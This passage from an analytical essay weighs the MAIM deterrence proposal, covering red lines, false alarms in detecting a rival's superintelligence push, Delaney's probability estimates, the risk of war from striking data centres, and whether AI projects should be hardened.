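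Abecassis and his critics disagree most about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence explosion to take months to years, but even within that range, some explosions would be too fast for the escalation ladder. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher arrives four months before superintelligence. Suppose the follower needs a month to confirm that the leader has crossed the line. It then spends a month on covert sabotage and another on open cyberattacks, waiting each time to see whether the leader backs down. It would be ready to order physical strikes after three months, with one month left. If the explosion took two years, the follower would have plenty of time for these steps.

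The follower could skip steps on the escalation ladder, but Delaney points out that gradual escalation shows the leader where the red lines are and gives both sides a chance to negotiate. A follower that went straight to strikes would gain two months but lose both benefits.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr raises a further problem with late red lines. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike. This gives the leader a reason to hurry through the stage that MAIM is supposed to discourage.

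Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see both from a distance, and in the 2026 model of physical attacks, closing chip factories also caused the longest delay when it happened early. But states would have to accept losing some of the benefits of advanced AI before anyone could prove the danger.

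Hendrycks and Khoja don't think red lines have to be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but the risk makes it more careful.

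But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American nuclear threat as an argument against MAIM. If China believes that a damaging cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, it may not dare to sabotage an American AI project. A vague threat that protects the power grid could protect data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja would have to answer that a state facing domination will take risks that it wouldn't take to attack a power grid. That is plausible only if the state is convinced that domination is near.

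### Would the follower see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the threat of a delay would deter a project that is ahead, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power fairly well, but they may miss a better algorithm. As an example, he cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. There are also many companies to watch, and each has a reason to hide its progress once a rival threatens to attack it.

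A follower may miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a project that was no threat. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China buys large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme, and the United States mistakes the purchase for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the follower's analysts think there is a 10% chance that the leader has fully automated its research. Their methods would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where it had and in 20% of cases where it hadn't. When an alarm comes, the chance that it is correct is

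(10% × 80%) / (10% × 80% + 90% × 20%) = 31%.

If the follower attacked after every alarm, more than two thirds of its attacks would hit a project that had not crossed the red line. Waiting for a second, independent alarm would raise the chance that the project had crossed it to 64%, but the follower would then miss 36% of real crossings instead of 20%. Waiting would also take time the follower may not have.

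A short lead makes this worse in one way, because a follower only weeks from losing the race has no time to wait for better evidence, and the leader knows that. Arnold fears that each side might decide to attack first because it expects the other to do so.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies. They also hope that AI systems could one day check a project's code and report whether the project follows the rules, without revealing its secrets. Abecassis considers the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but the follower can't make a believable threat until it can see what the leader is doing. He thinks the follower might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI to get that access.

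Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that rivals would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. Agreed inspections would also be better than mutual suspicion, but they can't give a follower earlier warning unless they are in place when the race begins.

### Delaney's 25%

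Delaney's review puts a number on the whole argument. He divides it into three premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

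Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that threats and attacks both prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone and slow AI development by six months or more.

For the race itself, the relevant number is the chance that China both fears American superintelligence and delays it by six months. The delay is already part of his second premise, so on his figures that chance is 70% × 60%, or 42%. This consists of a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and a 17% chance that it keeps racing, having lost six months.

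The implications of the six-month bar depend heavily on the size of the lead. The table's last column assumes the leader needs three months to turn superintelligence into power.

| Lead | Effect of a six-month delay | Delay that denies the leader a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Follower moves four months ahead | None needed |
| 6 months | The two are level | More than 3 months |
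| 9 months | Leader is still three months ahead | More than 6 months |

If the leader is six months ahead, a four-month delay would leave it too little time to convert its lead, but Delaney's definition counts that delay as a failure. Lowering the threshold to three or four months would therefore raise the credence in the second premise. Even if that premise were certain, the final result would be 42%, the product of the other two credences (70% × 60%).

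His reasons for the 60% are almost entirely about whether China would be willing to attack. He discusses China's fear of American domination, its fear of retaliation, the lack of clear red lines and the hope of catching up quickly without attacking. He says little about whether the attacks would cause a six-month delay. He does discuss the possibility that the United States could continue in protected or scattered data centres, but only under the third premise.

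That matters because the cyber attacks in Dean's forecast fall far short of the required delay. China would need physical attacks, probably large ones, to achieve it. Delaney lists possible attacks from cyber attacks to nuclear detonations, and he considers each step much less likely than the milder ones. Suppose someone accepts his other two numbers but thinks that cyber attacks can't cause a six-month delay and that there is only a 20% chance that China goes further and succeeds. The result then falls from 25% to about 8%.

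Delaney says his numbers are personal probability estimates and notes that others disagree with him on many details. A war over Taiwan could change his estimates quickly, because attacks on American soil would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting.

### Would a state risk war for a limited delay?

The attacks most likely to cause a long delay are also the most likely to start a nuclear war. Cyber attacks between rivals are already common, but missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres would be unprecedented. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. The American government might therefore think a nuclear attack was under way.

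The more likely a delay is to change the outcome, the more risk it is worth. The table extends the earlier example, in which the leader needs three months to convert its lead and every lead from two to nine months is equally likely.

| Delay | Chance that it denies the leader a decisive advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 days | 6% |
| 1 month | 14% |
| 3 months | 43% |
| 6 months or more | 86% |

In the remaining 14% of cases, the lead is too short to give a decisive advantage even without a delay. Delaney's threshold of six months happens to be the shortest delay that works for every lead in the range. That is reasonable for an attacker that wants to be sure, but a shorter delay has a fair chance of working.

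Each percentage in the table is the highest risk of war a follower should accept if it considers war as bad as domination and is certain that a leader with a decisive advantage would dominate it. The acceptable risk halves if the follower thinks domination is only 50% likely, and halves again if it considers war twice as bad as domination. With both adjustments, the acceptable risk is about 11% for a three-month delay and 1.4% for a 12-day delay. Even a cyber attack might carry a risk above 1.4% if the victim had threatened a nuclear response.

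RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they considered three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

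If they are right, MAIM's defenders are focusing on the less likely attacker. Unlike a follower, which would attack to prevent a monopoly, a leader would attack to preserve one. An American leader would also find physical attacks easier than China would, and the resulting longer lead would make a bid for dominance more likely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more worried. They argue that a government races because it thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. If it is right, and states put their survival first, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. A government that races for this reason should therefore also believe that racing puts it at risk of attack.

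These conclusions differ mainly because it isn't clear that governments will believe powerful AI brings a decisive advantage. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way won't risk war for a three-month delay. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from RAND's work on preventive attack that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, people who explain the technology to policymakers may be adding to the danger.

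RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A limited delay adds to this discouragement, because the follower would be accepting certain and immediate retaliation to gain a few months that might not matter.

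By 2026, mainstream security debate in Washington included striking data centres. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from an American security think tank, proposed that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI first. Critics widely called the proposal reckless, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Wildeford and Delaney had argued in 2025 that most people considered missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. The CNAS report supports Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms against such strikes would change as security experts took superintelligence more seriously, though it is one think tank's proposal and not government policy.

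### Should projects be easy or hard to sabotage?

MAIM works only if the leader's project stays vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They want states to agree to build data centres far from cities and not to fortify them. Delaney lists forgoing security level 5 as a recommendation for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Rivals could then see more of what a project was doing, and cyber attacks would be effective enough that nobody would need missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier to steal the leader's models, and theft can shorten the lead by more than sabotage does.

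Mazarr thinks this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side would be constantly ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared that, without a clear threshold for an attack, the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect and disperse its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient, without disrupting its progress.

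Making attacks less effective would shorten the delay they cause and so reduce the temptation to launch them. It would also protect a leader that really was trying to dominate. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single step would let one state dominate the rest. In effect, he expects the conversion time W to be long compared with the lead. If W is short and the leader can withstand attacks, the follower will have lost its last means of slowing the leader down.
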